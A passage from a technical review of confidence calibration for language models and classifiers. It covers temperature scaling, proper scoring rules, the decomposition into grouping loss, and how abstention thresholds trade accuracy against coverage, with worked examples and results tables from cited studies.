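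According to Rabanser and Papernot, Le-Coz and colleagues (2024) found that histogram binning, vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling consistently lowered AUROC. For binning, ties within bins and chance reversals between bins are enough to explain the drop. For the other methods, overfitting is a likely cause. With 1,000 options, vector scaling has 2,000 parameters to fit and matrix scaling has about a million, while temperature scaling has one. Mattei and Loureiro note that matrix scaling can compete with temperature scaling when the fit is carefully constrained.

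AUROC can be misleading when a method changes the answers. Suppose a model favours option A in multiple-choice tests, and a shift corrects many of the resulting errors. If most of the corrected errors had low confidence, the remaining errors are harder to tell from correct answers by their confidence, and AUROC may fall even though the model is more accurate. The accuracy–coverage curve gives a fairer comparison because it counts the corrected answers.

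### Temperature inside a language model

When a language model writes out its answer, the temperature rescales the logits at every token. This can change the order of whole answers, even answers to the same question.

Suppose the first word of a model's answer is "New" with probability 0.6 and "Boston" with probability 0.4. If it is "New", the next word is "York" with probability 0.6 or "Haven" with probability 0.4, and if it is "Boston", the answer ends there.

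| Answer | T = 1 | T = 0.5, token by token | T = 0.5, whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| New York | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| New Haven | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The last column squares the probability of each whole answer and rescales the results to add up to 1, which keeps the answers in the same order. Applying the temperature token by token puts "New York" first, because it sharpens the choice of "New" and then the choice of "York". Mattei and Loureiro explain that language models apply the temperature token by token because applying it to whole answers requires a sum over every possible text. They also construct a two-token model whose output becomes more varied as the temperature falls over some range, the opposite of what users expect.

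Temperature also affects confidence scores based on repeated sampling. Suppose a model answers two questions, each with two possible answers, and gives its favourite a probability of 0.999 on the first and 0.99 on the second. Ten samples will all agree 99% of the time on the first question and 90% of the time on the second, so both questions usually score 1.0. At T = 2, the favourites have probabilities of 0.97 and 0.91, and all ten samples agree only 73% and 38% of the time. Temperature can't change the underlying order of the questions when each has two options, but at T = 2 the scores from ten samples reflect that order more often.

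Lamb and colleagues tested whether a fitted temperature improves both calibration and discrimination. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered TriviaQA and Natural Questions from memory, and SQuAD from a passage in the prompt. They fitted temperatures on about 60,000 questions from each dataset and tested them on 2,000 others. For each question, they sampled ten answers and grouped them by meaning.

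They compared seven ways of turning the groups into a confidence score. The table shows results for one, which weights each sampled answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The calibration error is a version of ECE with equal numbers of answers in each bin. In each pair, the first figure is for a fixed temperature and the second for the fitted one.

| Question set | Model | Fitted T | Calibration error | AUROC |
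|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama | 1.63 | 0.056 → 0.055 | 0.832 → 0.849 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen | 2.07 | 0.159 → 0.066 | 0.831 → 0.870 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | 1.18 | 0.051 → 0.061 | 0.849 → 0.865 |
| Natural Questions | Llama | 2.00 | 0.156 → 0.087 | 0.741 → 0.810 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen | 2.41 | 0.318 → 0.084 | 0.747 → 0.799 |
| Natural Questions | Mistral | 1.70 | 0.101 → 0.053 | 0.780 → 0.798 |
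| SQuAD | Llama | 1.38 | 0.065 → 0.086 | 0.737 → 0.773 |
| SQuAD | Qwen | 2.20 | 0.048 → 0.060 | 0.654 → 0.702 |
| SQuAD | Mistral | 1.09 | 0.099 → 0.110 | 0.77 → 0.78 |

The study tested two fixed temperatures, 0.5 and 1.0, and the table uses the results labelled 0.5, which are usually better. The labels may be swapped, because when the fitted temperature is close to 1, as for Mistral on SQuAD, its results are close to those labelled 0.5 and far from those labelled 1.0. If they are swapped, the table compares the fitted temperature with the unmodified model.

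AUROC rose in all nine cases, but calibration error fell in only five. On SQuAD, where the models already got about 95% of questions right, calibration became slightly worse for all three. The other confidence scores gave less consistent gains in AUROC. Mistral's AUROC on Natural Questions fell from 0.748 to 0.728 when the confidence score was the plain share of samples that agree.

Part of the gain in AUROC comes from changes in the answers being graded. The researchers graded the answer from the group with the highest confidence, and changing the temperature produces new samples, which sometimes changes which group that is. In a separate test with Qwen, they instead graded the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token, which is the same at every temperature. They scored confidence by how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings. In this test, the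 fitted temperature raised AUROC by 0.054 on SQuAD, compared with 0.114 when the graded answer could change. The gain was 0.016 on TriviaQA and 0.009 on Natural Questions. The ranking itself therefore improved, but by less than the gains in the main results.

Fewer ties among unanimous answers could explain some of this, but probably not all. Taking more samples should also break ties, yet Llama's AUROC on Natural Questions hardly changed as the number of samples rose from 5 to 25. Lamb and colleagues suggest that a single temperature works well because, unlike more flexible methods, it cannot overfit to filler words. That might explain why it beat those methods, but not why it improved the ranking.

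### When the monotone argument applies

The theorem applies when the new score depends only on the old score and always rises with it. Methods that share a name may not all meet this condition. "Temperature scaling" can mean dividing all the logits by T or dividing the log-odds of a single confidence score by T, for instance when a model's stated confidence is available but its logits are not. The second procedure is Platt scaling without a shift, and it leaves AUROC unchanged.

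| Method | What it changes | Can the answer change? | Can the order across questions change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, positive slope | the confidence score | no | no |
| Isotonic regression | the confidence score | no | ties only |
| Histogram binning | the confidence score | no | yes |
| Temperature scaling, two options | all the logits | no | no |
| Temperature scaling, three or more options | all the logits | no | yes |
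| Logit normalisation | all the logits | no | yes |
| Vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling | all the logits or log-probabilities | yes | yes |
| Token-level temperature with sampling | the logits at every token | yes | yes |

For temperature scaling with three or more options, the monotone argument is only approximate, though the approximation is often good. Rabanser and Papernot tested three image classifiers on a dataset with 100 categories and found that temperature scaling improved calibration but had almost no effect on selective prediction. Even with 1,000 categories, fitting T to the log loss changed VGG16's AUROC by only 0.001. A four-option test leaves less room for reordering, especially if the fitted temperature is close to 1. But the same fitting method raised EfficientNet-V2-XL's AUROC by 0.038, so the approximation can fail when a model spreads probability over many unlikely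 options. An engineer who has saved the logits can check by computing AUROC before and after scaling.

The argument is not useful even as an approximation for token-level temperature with sampling, because changing the temperature produces new samples, and both the answers and their scores can change.

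## Measuring how much of the error recalibration can remove

AUROC and ECE are in different units, so comparing them does not show whether poor calibration or poor discrimination is the bigger problem. A proper scoring rule measures both in the same units. Its average splits into three parts, only one of which recalibration can remove.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a confidence score into a loss once we know whether the answer was right. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the two most common rules, both mentioned earlier, are

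Brier loss = (s − y)²

log loss = −ln(s) if the answer is right, −ln(1 − s) if it is wrong

A rule is proper if no score has a lower expected loss than the true chance of being right. The absolute difference between the score s and the outcome y is not a proper rule. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a score of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42 under this rule and a score of 1 has 0.30, so exaggerating confidence lowers the expected loss. Under the Brier rule, which is proper, the same two scores have expected losses of 0.21 and 0.30.

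Log loss penalizes confident errors much more heavily than Brier loss does. A wrong answer with confidence 0.99 has a log loss of 4.6, and one with confidence 0.9999 has 9.2, while the Brier loss never exceeds 1.

### Splitting the loss into three parts

A language model usually samples its answers, so it may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Let x be the question and define

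t(x) = P(answer is right | question = x)

As before, q(s) is the accuracy of all answers with confidence s, so q is the average of t over the answers that share a score. For the Brier loss,

average of (s − y)² = average of (s − q)² + average of (q − t)² + average of t(1 − t)

The first term is miscalibration, the squared gap between a score and the accuracy at that score. The second is the grouping loss, which comes from giving the same score to questions that the model has different chances of answering correctly. The third is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the question and the model's exact chance of answering it correctly.

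To prove the formula, we first write the error on a single question as s − y = (s − t) + (t − y). Over many attempts y averages t, so the cross term in the square averages zero and the mean squared error is (s − t)² + t(1 − t). We then group the answers by score and write s − t as (s − q) + (q − t). Within each group, s − q is constant and t averages q, so the cross term again averages zero and the mean of (s − t)² is (s − q)² plus the variance of t. Averaging over the groups gives the formula. The proof assumes that the question alone determines the score. If the score also depends on which answer the model sampled, x must include the answer.

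A confidence score can be well calibrated overall and still have grouping loss. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated score that is too low for questions about state capitals and too high for academic citations. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) found a real case when they asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people. Its confidence nearly matched its accuracy overall, but while the match was satisfactory for American and French people, it was very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

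This way of splitting the loss comes from weather forecasting. According to *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025), Sanders separated miscalibration from the rest of the Brier loss in 1963, and Murphy divided the rest in 1973. Bröcker extended the result to other proper scores in 2009, and Kull and Flach introduced the grouping loss in 2015. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) state the split for any proper loss and match each part to a remedy. Recalibration can reduce only the miscalibration. Reducing the grouping loss requires a score that keeps more information about the question, and reducing the remaining uncertainty requires information that the question doesn't contain.

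Many papers use the forecasters' version, which *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) sets out:

Brier loss = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution is the variance of q, and a high value means good discrimination. Uncertainty here is a(1 − a), where a is the model's overall accuracy. This version does not require estimating t, but it cannot separate the grouping loss from the uncertainty that remains given the question.

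In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a trained confidence head had the highest resolution of any method tested (0.064) and a reliability error of 0.07. Recalibration could remove most of that error and keep most of the resolution.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers the easy half of a set of questions correctly 90% of the time and the hard half 10% of the time. The first row of the table is an example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado.

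| Confidence on easy and hard questions | Brier loss | Miscalibration | Grouping loss | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

The model's overall accuracy is 0.5, so a constant score of 0.8 has a miscalibration of (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09. Recalibration can remove that 0.09 by replacing 0.8 with 0.5. The grouping loss stays at 0.16, because 0.5 is still 0.4 away from the true chance of a correct answer on every question.

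The scores in the third row have a loss of 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 from a constant score of 0.5. Because the scores differ between easy and hard questions, recalibration can change them to 0.9 and 0.1, which reduces the loss to 0.09.

Log loss splits in the same way. For the constant score of 0.8, the total is 0.92, made up of 0.22 for miscalibration, 0.37 for grouping and 0.33 for remaining uncertainty. With log loss, the grouping part equals the information the question gives about correctness once the score is known.

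The uncertainty that remains depends on what x includes. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions whose chances of a right answer were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A constant confidence of 0.5 had a Brier loss of 0.25. A score equal to each question's true chance had a loss of 0.17, so about 0.08 of the constant's loss was grouping loss. An oracle that reported whether each answer was right had a loss of zero, so the 0.17 was irreducible only if x included the question but not the answer.

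### A staged test for a trained model

Nobody knows q or t for a real model, but an engineer can estimate the parts of the loss without changing the model's weights:

1. Record the model's answers and confidence scores on labelled questions, set some aside as a test set, and compute the average loss of the original scores on it.
2. Fit a recalibrator on the other questions and compute the test loss of the recalibrated scores.
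3. On those same other questions, fit a predictor of correctness that sees the original score and also the question, the answer or the model's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes internally while reading the text. Compute its test loss.

The fall in loss from step 1 to step 2 measures the error that rescaling repairs. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues prove that, for any proper loss, miscalibration equals the original loss minus the loss of q, the function of the score with the lowest loss. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) recommends measuring this difference on data not used to fit the recalibrator. The result is useful even if the recalibrator is poor, because it still measures the improvement from adding that recalibrator.

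A fitted recalibrator usually does worse than q, so the test tends to underestimate miscalibration. *V-ECE* (2026) finds the same for a wider family of calibration errors. Fitting and testing the recalibrator on the same answers biases the estimate upwards, whereas cross-validation biases it downwards.

The further drop in loss from step 2 to step 3 is a lower bound on how much new signals could reduce the loss, since a better predictor or richer inputs might reduce it more. If the loss does not drop, the predictor may have failed to detect the differences between questions. The bound also depends on a good fit in step 2. A poor recalibrator leaves some miscalibration behind, and the predictor in step 3 may correct it, which would look like a gain from new information. Trying several recalibrators in step 2 reduces this risk.

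Chen and colleagues ran a version of this test on Llama, Mistral and Mixtral models. They wrote questions about birth years, company founders and composers, roughly 10,000 of each, and kept half for testing. They measured confidence as either the probability the model stated or the agreement between its sampled answers. They used isotonic regression for step 2. For step 3, they used a decision tree to sort the questions into eight groups by the model's hidden states, then fitted a separate isotonic regression to each group.

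| Questions | Model and confidence score | Original loss | After recalibration | After recalibration by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth years | Mistral-7B, stated | 1.502 | 0.111 | 0.110 |
| Founders | Llama-7B, stated | 1.056 | 0.264 | 0.261 |
| Composers | Mistral-7B, stated | 1.285 | 0.341 | 0.266 |
| Composers | Llama-7B, agreement | 0.587 | 0.339 | 0.271 |
| Birth years | Llama-13B, agreement | 0.645 | 0.310 | 0.266 |
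| Composers | Mistral-7B, agreement | 0.242 | 0.203 | 0.190 |

Some of these losses exceed 1, apparently because the study adds the squared errors for "right" and "wrong", which doubles the Brier loss defined above. Both steps lowered the loss in all 17 combinations of model, score and question type, and the first step always lowered it more. The reduction from the second step ranged from 0.0004 to 0.075. Rescaling produced nearly all of the total reduction for Mistral's stated confidence about birth years, but for its stated confidence about composers, the hidden states contained useful information that the score lacked.

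The estimated grouping loss sometimes rose after ordinary isotonic regression, for example from 0.047 to 0.088 for Llama-7B's agreement score on composers. This may be because isotonic regression creates ties, which can put dissimilar questions in the same group. On open-ended questions, recalibrating by group had no advantage over ordinary recalibration.

### Reading the results

Small test sets give noisy estimates of how much recalibration reduces the loss. In the worked example, replacing 0.8 with 0.5 lowers the average loss by 0.09, but it raises the loss on each right answer by 0.21 and lowers it on each wrong one by 0.39. The estimated improvement therefore has a standard error of 0.03 with 100 test answers and just under 0.01 with 1,000. Many of the second-step gains in Chen and colleagues' experiment would be too small to detect in a test set of that size.

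Comparing accuracy between groups directly is even riskier, because chance differences can look like grouping loss. Suppose answers with a score of 0.7 fall into two equal groups with true accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, so that the grouping loss is 0.01. If both groups instead had a true accuracy of 0.7, sampling 12 answers from each would still produce an apparent grouping loss of about 0.009 on average. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) subtracts an estimate of this chance variation. It also corrects for differences in accuracy within a bin that come from differences in score. It forms the groups on one half of the data and measures accuracy on the other. Even with these corrections, its simulations suggest using about a dozen answers for every group in every bin. With 15 bins and eight groups in each, that is 1,440 answers to measure accuracy and another 1,440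 to form the groups.

Binning also makes the forecasters' formula approximate. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the binned terms differed from the actual Brier loss by 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence, which varied widely within bins.

A recalibrator can overfit too. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recalibrated several credit risk classifiers on a separate sample and tested them on new cases. The log loss of a logistic regression fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but that of a random forest rose from 0.52 to 0.63. In theory the best recalibration never raises the expected loss, so a rise like this comes from the particular function that was fitted. The forest's Brier loss hardly changed, which shows how much the measured effect of recalibration can depend on the scoring rule.

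When labelled answers are scarce, cross-fitting makes better use of them. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* splits the answers into five parts, fits the recalibrator on four, and applies it to the fifth. It repeats this for each part, so every answer gets a score from a recalibrator fitted without it. This still overestimates how well recalibration will work on new material, because similar questions appear on both sides of every split, so the paper also holds out an entire question set.

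Grouping loss can appear when the topic changes. Perez-Lebel and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BART to recognise five topics in questions from Yahoo Answers. They found no evidence of grouping loss on those topics but did find it on five unseen topics, both before and after recalibration. A test on familiar topics may therefore make recalibration look sufficient when it is not sufficient for the questions users will ask.

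Grouping loss, even when measured well, may not affect decisions. Suppose a system answers whenever its chance of being right is at least 0.5. It should answer questions with a 0.6 chance and questions with a 0.8 chance, so giving them all a score of 0.7 does no harm. If the threshold is 0.7, it should answer only the 0.8 questions, but the shared score makes it answer both kinds. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) derive upper and lower bounds on how much grouping loss harms decisions. In their experiments with text classifiers, the bounds identified the cases where fine-tuning improved decisions beyond what recalibration achieved.

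### Why a low ECE is not enough

A recalibrator can achieve a very low ECE by moving every score close to the model's average accuracy. In the worked example, 500 easy questions have calibrated scores of 0.9 and 500 hard questions have calibrated scores of 0.1. A recalibrator could change these to 0.52 and 0.48. With 15 equal-width bins, both new scores fall into the same bin, where the average confidence is 0.5 and the accuracy is about 0.5, so the ECE is close to zero.

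Chance variation in accuracy gives the original scores an average ECE of about 0.011 and the squeezed scores about 0.008. The squeezed scores therefore have a slightly better ECE, although squeezing raises the Brier loss from 0.09 to 0.234. Squeezing keeps the scores in the same order, so another recalibration could reverse it, but nobody could tell from a score of 0.52 that an answer is 90% likely to be right. Rounding both scores to 0.5 would remove even the order, without changing the ECE.

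As in the ten-answer example, giving every answer a confidence equal to the average accuracy can score as well on ECE as giving each answer its true chance of being correct. Xia and colleagues conclude from this that ECE is not a proper scoring rule. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning, therefore reports AUROC and the Brier score alongside ECE.

The change in ECE is also an unreliable measure of how much recalibration helps. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) compared several ways of estimating this improvement. Only the change in the Brier score gave provably unbiased estimates. The others depended on the size of the test set or substantially underestimated the improvement.

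### How CalArena compares recalibrators

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to compare dozens of recalibration methods on nearly 1,800 model-dataset pairs, covering image and tabular data. Its main measure, post-hoc improvement, is the Brier loss on test data before recalibration minus the loss after it.

No function of the original output can reduce the sum of grouping loss and remaining uncertainty, so any improvement must come from better calibration. Merging scores that separate more accurate answers from less accurate ones adds to the loss. In the worked example, replacing the scores 0.9 and 0.7 with a constant 0.5 would cut the ECE from 0.30 to zero but reduce the Brier loss by only 0.02, while proper recalibration would reduce it by 0.18. If the scores were already 0.9 and 0.1, the constant would increase the Brier loss by 0.16.

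CalArena ranks methods by win rate, the average share of competitors each method beats, and includes the unrecalibrated scores as a competitor. On two-class problems, the best methods overall were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the log-odds and beta calibration. Beta calibration resembles Platt scaling but has separate slopes for ln(s) and ln(1 − s). Quadratic scaling adds a squared term, which lets the fitted curve change direction, so it does not always preserve the order of the scores.

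Recalibration helped some models more than others. For older types of model on tabular data, the best recalibration method won about 60% of its comparisons and the original scores won about 50%, so there was little for recalibration to fix. For two-class image problems, the best method won more than 80% and the original scores won less than 20%.

Binning methods ranked well on ECE, but recalibrating with them often increased the Brier loss. Smooth methods did better, and isotonic regression with its steps joined by straight lines beat the standard version. Requiring the map to preserve order also improved a recalibrator built from CatBoost, a general-purpose tree-based classifier.

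With more than two classes, structured matrix scaling worked best. It penalises large parameters by an amount that depends on the number of classes and labelled examples. Ordinary matrix scaling has just as many parameters but hardly improved on temperature scaling, so how the parameters were constrained mattered more than how many there were.

CalArena includes no language models, so its ranking of methods may not hold for them. On tasks with several classes, its main measure covers the probability of every class, while a language model's confidence score usually concerns only the answer it gives.

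## What each property is worth when a model may abstain

A model that may abstain decides whether to answer each question, so we can measure the value of its confidence scores by counting the right answers it gives and the wrong answers it avoids.

### The abstention threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. If an answer has a chance p of being right, giving it earns on average

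p − c(1 − p)

This is better than abstaining exactly when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses c points and abstaining scores zero, a model with calibrated scores should answer when its confidence exceeds c/(1 + c). The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 for 3 and 0.95 for 19. If there is no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess.

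Someone who wants answers only above a confidence of t can also use the rule to set the penalty, at t/(1 − t), as *Answer or Abstain* (2026) does. The paper notes that this is a rescaled form of a rule Chow published in 1970. Other point scales lead to the same threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gives language models two versions of the rule for t = 0.75. In the first, a wrong answer loses 3 points and "I don't know" earns nothing. In the second, a wrong answer earns nothing and "I don't know" earns 0.75.

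In the earlier example, the model gets the easy half of its questions right 90% of the time and the hard half 10% of the time. If c = 3, it averages 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −1 point per question when it answers everything, and 0.5 × (0.9 − 3 × 0.1) = 0.3 points when it answers only the easy half.

| Confidence | Points per question, threshold 0.75 | Points per question, best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on all questions | −1 | 0 |
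| 0.95 on easy, 0.8 on hard | −1 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 on easy, 0.1 on hard | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The scores in the top two rows are overconfident, and a user who trusts them loses a point per question. Recalibration would stop the loss in both, but it would produce a gain only where the model already gives easy questions higher scores than hard ones. Discrimination determines which combinations of accuracy and coverage a system can reach, and calibration lets the user predict which of them a given threshold will produce.

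A model with calibrated scores cannot lose points on average, because its answers scored above a threshold t are right more than a fraction t of the time. A negative total is therefore a sign of miscalibration. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared two confidence scores for answers from Qwen3-14B, an open model. One was P(True), and the other came from a copy of the model fine-tuned to judge answers. They fitted Platt scaling to each score on 500 TriviaQA questions and applied thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

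On new TriviaQA questions, the system answered 20.2% of the time with P(True), and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. With the fine-tuned judge, it answered 30.9% of the time, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. Giving more answers with fewer errors requires a better accuracy–coverage curve, so this gain came from discrimination. On the NQ-Open question set, even the judge earned less than abstaining on everything, so at one or both thresholds the answers were right less often than the threshold required. Terven and colleagues had not refitted the scaling for the new questions.

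Software usually has to apply the threshold, because models are bad at applying it themselves. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for mistakes and found that models kept giving wrong answers when abstaining would have been better. Their average score became sharply negative on HLE and GPQA, two sets of very hard questions.

### Choosing a new threshold from labelled answers

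If only the scale is wrong, an engineer can move the threshold without changing the scores. To find the new threshold, the engineer sorts some labelled answers from most to least confident, keeps a running total that adds 1 for each right answer and subtracts c for each wrong one, and sets the threshold where the total is highest.

For example, when c = 1, the nominal threshold is 0.5. The mixed score from the ten-answer example gives every answer a confidence of at least 0.6, so this threshold keeps all ten and earns 6 − 4 = 2 points. On these answers, a threshold of 0.8 is better because it earns 3 points. Raising it to 0.9 brings the total back to 2.

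A few hundred labelled answers are often enough to set the threshold, because a small error in it has little effect on the expected score. The answers it adds or removes have a chance of being right close to c/(1 + c), so giving them scores about zero on average, the same as abstaining. Rabanser and Papernot estimate that a threshold chosen on m answers to reach a coverage of k will miss that coverage by about √(k(1 − k)/m). At 50% coverage, that is 5 percentage points with 100 answers and 1.6 with 1,000.

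High penalties require more labels. If c = 19, the engineer has to find where accuracy crosses 95%. Near that level, accuracy measured on 100 answers has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish 93% from 95%.

A threshold found this way suits only one penalty, whereas calibrated scores suit any. This matters when a system handles questions with different stakes or passes its confidence to users who set their own thresholds.

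### The oracle curve and the selective classification gap

The best conceivable score ranks every right answer above every wrong one. For a model with overall accuracy a, such a score would have the following accuracy at coverage k:

oracle accuracy = 1 if k ≤ a, and a / k if k > a

After k = a, the system has only wrong answers left to add. Rabanser and Papernot call the distance between this oracle curve and the real accuracy–coverage curve the selective classification gap. In the ten-answer example, the oracle accuracy at 70% coverage is 0.857 and the mixed score's accuracy is 0.714, a gap of 0.143. At 40% coverage the gap is 0.25. Averaging the gap over all levels of coverage gives a single number.

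Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources:

- **Noise in the task.** The question does not fully determine the right answer, so even the best possible model would sometimes be wrong.
- **Limited capacity.** The model is wrong where a better one would be right.
- **Ranking error.** The score keeps questions on which the model is likely to fail and drops questions on which it is likely to succeed.
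- **Sampling noise.** A finite test set gives uncertain estimates.
- **Practical faults.** These are mainly incomplete training and a change in the kind of question, along with tied scores and a badly placed threshold.

As before, t(x) is the model's chance of answering question x correctly. The ranking term at coverage k is

(average t over the share k of questions with the highest t) − (average t over the share k that the score keeps)

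Suppose the model from the easy-and-hard example has the same confidence on every question and answers half of them. That half is random, so its average t is 0.5, whereas the best half averages 0.9. The ranking term is therefore 0.4, out of a total gap of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The other 0.1 comes from occasional mistakes on easy questions, which no ranking of the questions could avoid. Applying a strictly increasing map to the confidences doesn't change which questions the model answers at any coverage, so the ranking term stays the same.

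Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is at most the sum of the terms, but their definition of the capacity term needs a correction, while the ranking term needs no change. For tasks with two labels, 0 and 1, they define the capacity term as the average difference between the classifier's chance of being right and the chance that the label is 1. Take a classifier that always predicts 1 on a task where the label is 1 only 30% of the time, whatever the input. At 30% coverage its gap is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The noise term is 0.3 and the capacity and ranking terms are both zero, so the sum is only 0.3, which is less than the gap. The inequality holds if the capacity term instead measures the shortfall from the best possible chance of being right. In this example, that shortfall is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

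### Which scores narrow the gap

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives the figures behind Rabanser and Papernot's finding about temperature scaling on images from 100 categories. Its comparison includes self-adaptive training, which gradually corrects doubtful training labels using the network's own predictions, and an ensemble, which averages the predictions of five separately trained networks.

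| Network | Measure | Raw | Temperature-scaled | Self-adaptive | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | Gap | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| Small CNN | ECE | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Gap | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| ResNet-18 | ECE | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Gap | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | ECE | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

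For the small network, temperature scaling achieved a lower ECE than the ensemble, but the ensemble closed about a quarter of the gap, while temperature scaling closed little of it. Better ranking may not explain the whole gain, because self-adaptive training and ensembles also change the predictions, and a more accurate classifier usually has a smaller gap.

Another test by Rabanser and Papernot suggests that ranking did play a part. They trained a small network to predict a classifier's mistakes from its internal features. On the same set of images, this network's advantage over the raw and temperature-scaled scores grew as the classifier trained. It gained almost no advantage over the self-adaptive and ensemble scores, apparently because they already flagged most of the mistakes it could find.

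They also ran a small test on language models. Moving from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to the 12-billion-parameter version raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 59.6% to 74.5% and reduced the average gap from 0.107 to 0.082. For the smaller model, temperature scaling lowered ECE without narrowing the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies reduced both.

The smaller model's gap was 0.018 on the quarter of MMLU questions where people and language models agreed most, and 0.316 on the quarter where they agreed least. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this difference to noise in the questions, but questions that are hard but not noisy could produce the same pattern.

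### The price of weak discrimination

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses a simulation to measure the effect of weak discrimination. The simulated model gets 25% of questions wrong and has almost perfect calibration. The table shows how many right answers it must withhold to reduce its errors to 5% of all questions.

| AUROC | Right answers discarded |
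|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or more | under 5% |

For the case with an AUROC of 0.71, Yona and colleagues drew 25,000 scores from two overlapping distributions, chosen to resemble published confidence data, and then calibrated them with isotonic regression. Before calibration, a threshold of τ keeps these shares:

wrong answers kept = (1 − τ)^1.3

right answers kept = 1 − τ^1.8

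At τ = 0.71, the system keeps 46% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, which are 5% of all questions. The formulas therefore predict a loss of 54% of the right answers, close to the 52% in the simulation.

The 5% target counts errors as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. The system answers only about 41% of questions, so about 12% of its answers are still wrong. Under the same formulas, reducing errors to 5% of the answers given would require discarding far more of the right answers, 97% in all.

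If a mistake loses 3 points, a model that answers everything averages 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0 points per question. Abstaining when the simulated score falls below the best threshold raises the average to 0.23. A perfect ranking would raise it to 0.75, so this score, with an AUROC of 0.71, provides less than a third of the possible gain from abstaining.

The share of right answers withheld depends on the shape of the confidence distributions as well as on AUROC. Suppose 42% of the wrong answers have very low confidence and all other answers are tied. AUROC is again 0.71, but reducing errors to 5% of all questions now means withholding 66% of the right answers. If instead 42% of the right answers have very high confidence and all other answers are tied, AUROC is still 0.71, but the share withheld is 46%. Reducing errors to 5% of the answers given would then mean withholding 54% of the right answers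 rather than 97%. Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the whole trade-off because a single AUROC does not show these differences.

In a survey of published AUROC values, most values for factual questions lay between 0.70 and 0.85. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) measured how widely a model's sampled answers spread over different meanings, and this measure had an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on facts in biographies.

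The survey is short, and the models it names are several generations old. AUROC also depends on the questions, since a mix of very easy and very hard ones is easier to rank. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models often lack the information needed to do much better.

The loss they calculate applies only if the system must either answer or abstain. They propose that it instead give the doubtful answer and express the doubt. If the system gives an answer a calibrated label of "60% likely", nothing is lost and readers can apply their own thresholds.

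### When to look something up

A system can also use a confidence threshold to decide when a model should consult a source. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested this in *Know When You're Wrong* with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model whose training ended with reinforcement learning. The model answered TriviaQA questions from memory, and a yes-or-no version of P(True) measured its confidence. If the confidence fell below a threshold, the system retrieved documents, had the model answer again, and kept the answer with the higher confidence.

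Xie and colleagues compared this model with a copy they had put through further supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how often each model retrieved documents and how many percentage points of accuracy it gained.

| Threshold | Original: retrieval rate | Original: gain | Fine-tuned: retrieval rate | Fine-tuned: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.0% | 9.09 | 1.6% | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 29.0% | 10.24 | 57.6% | 18.75 |
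| 0.9 | 30.6% | 10.62 | 83.5% | 19.66 |
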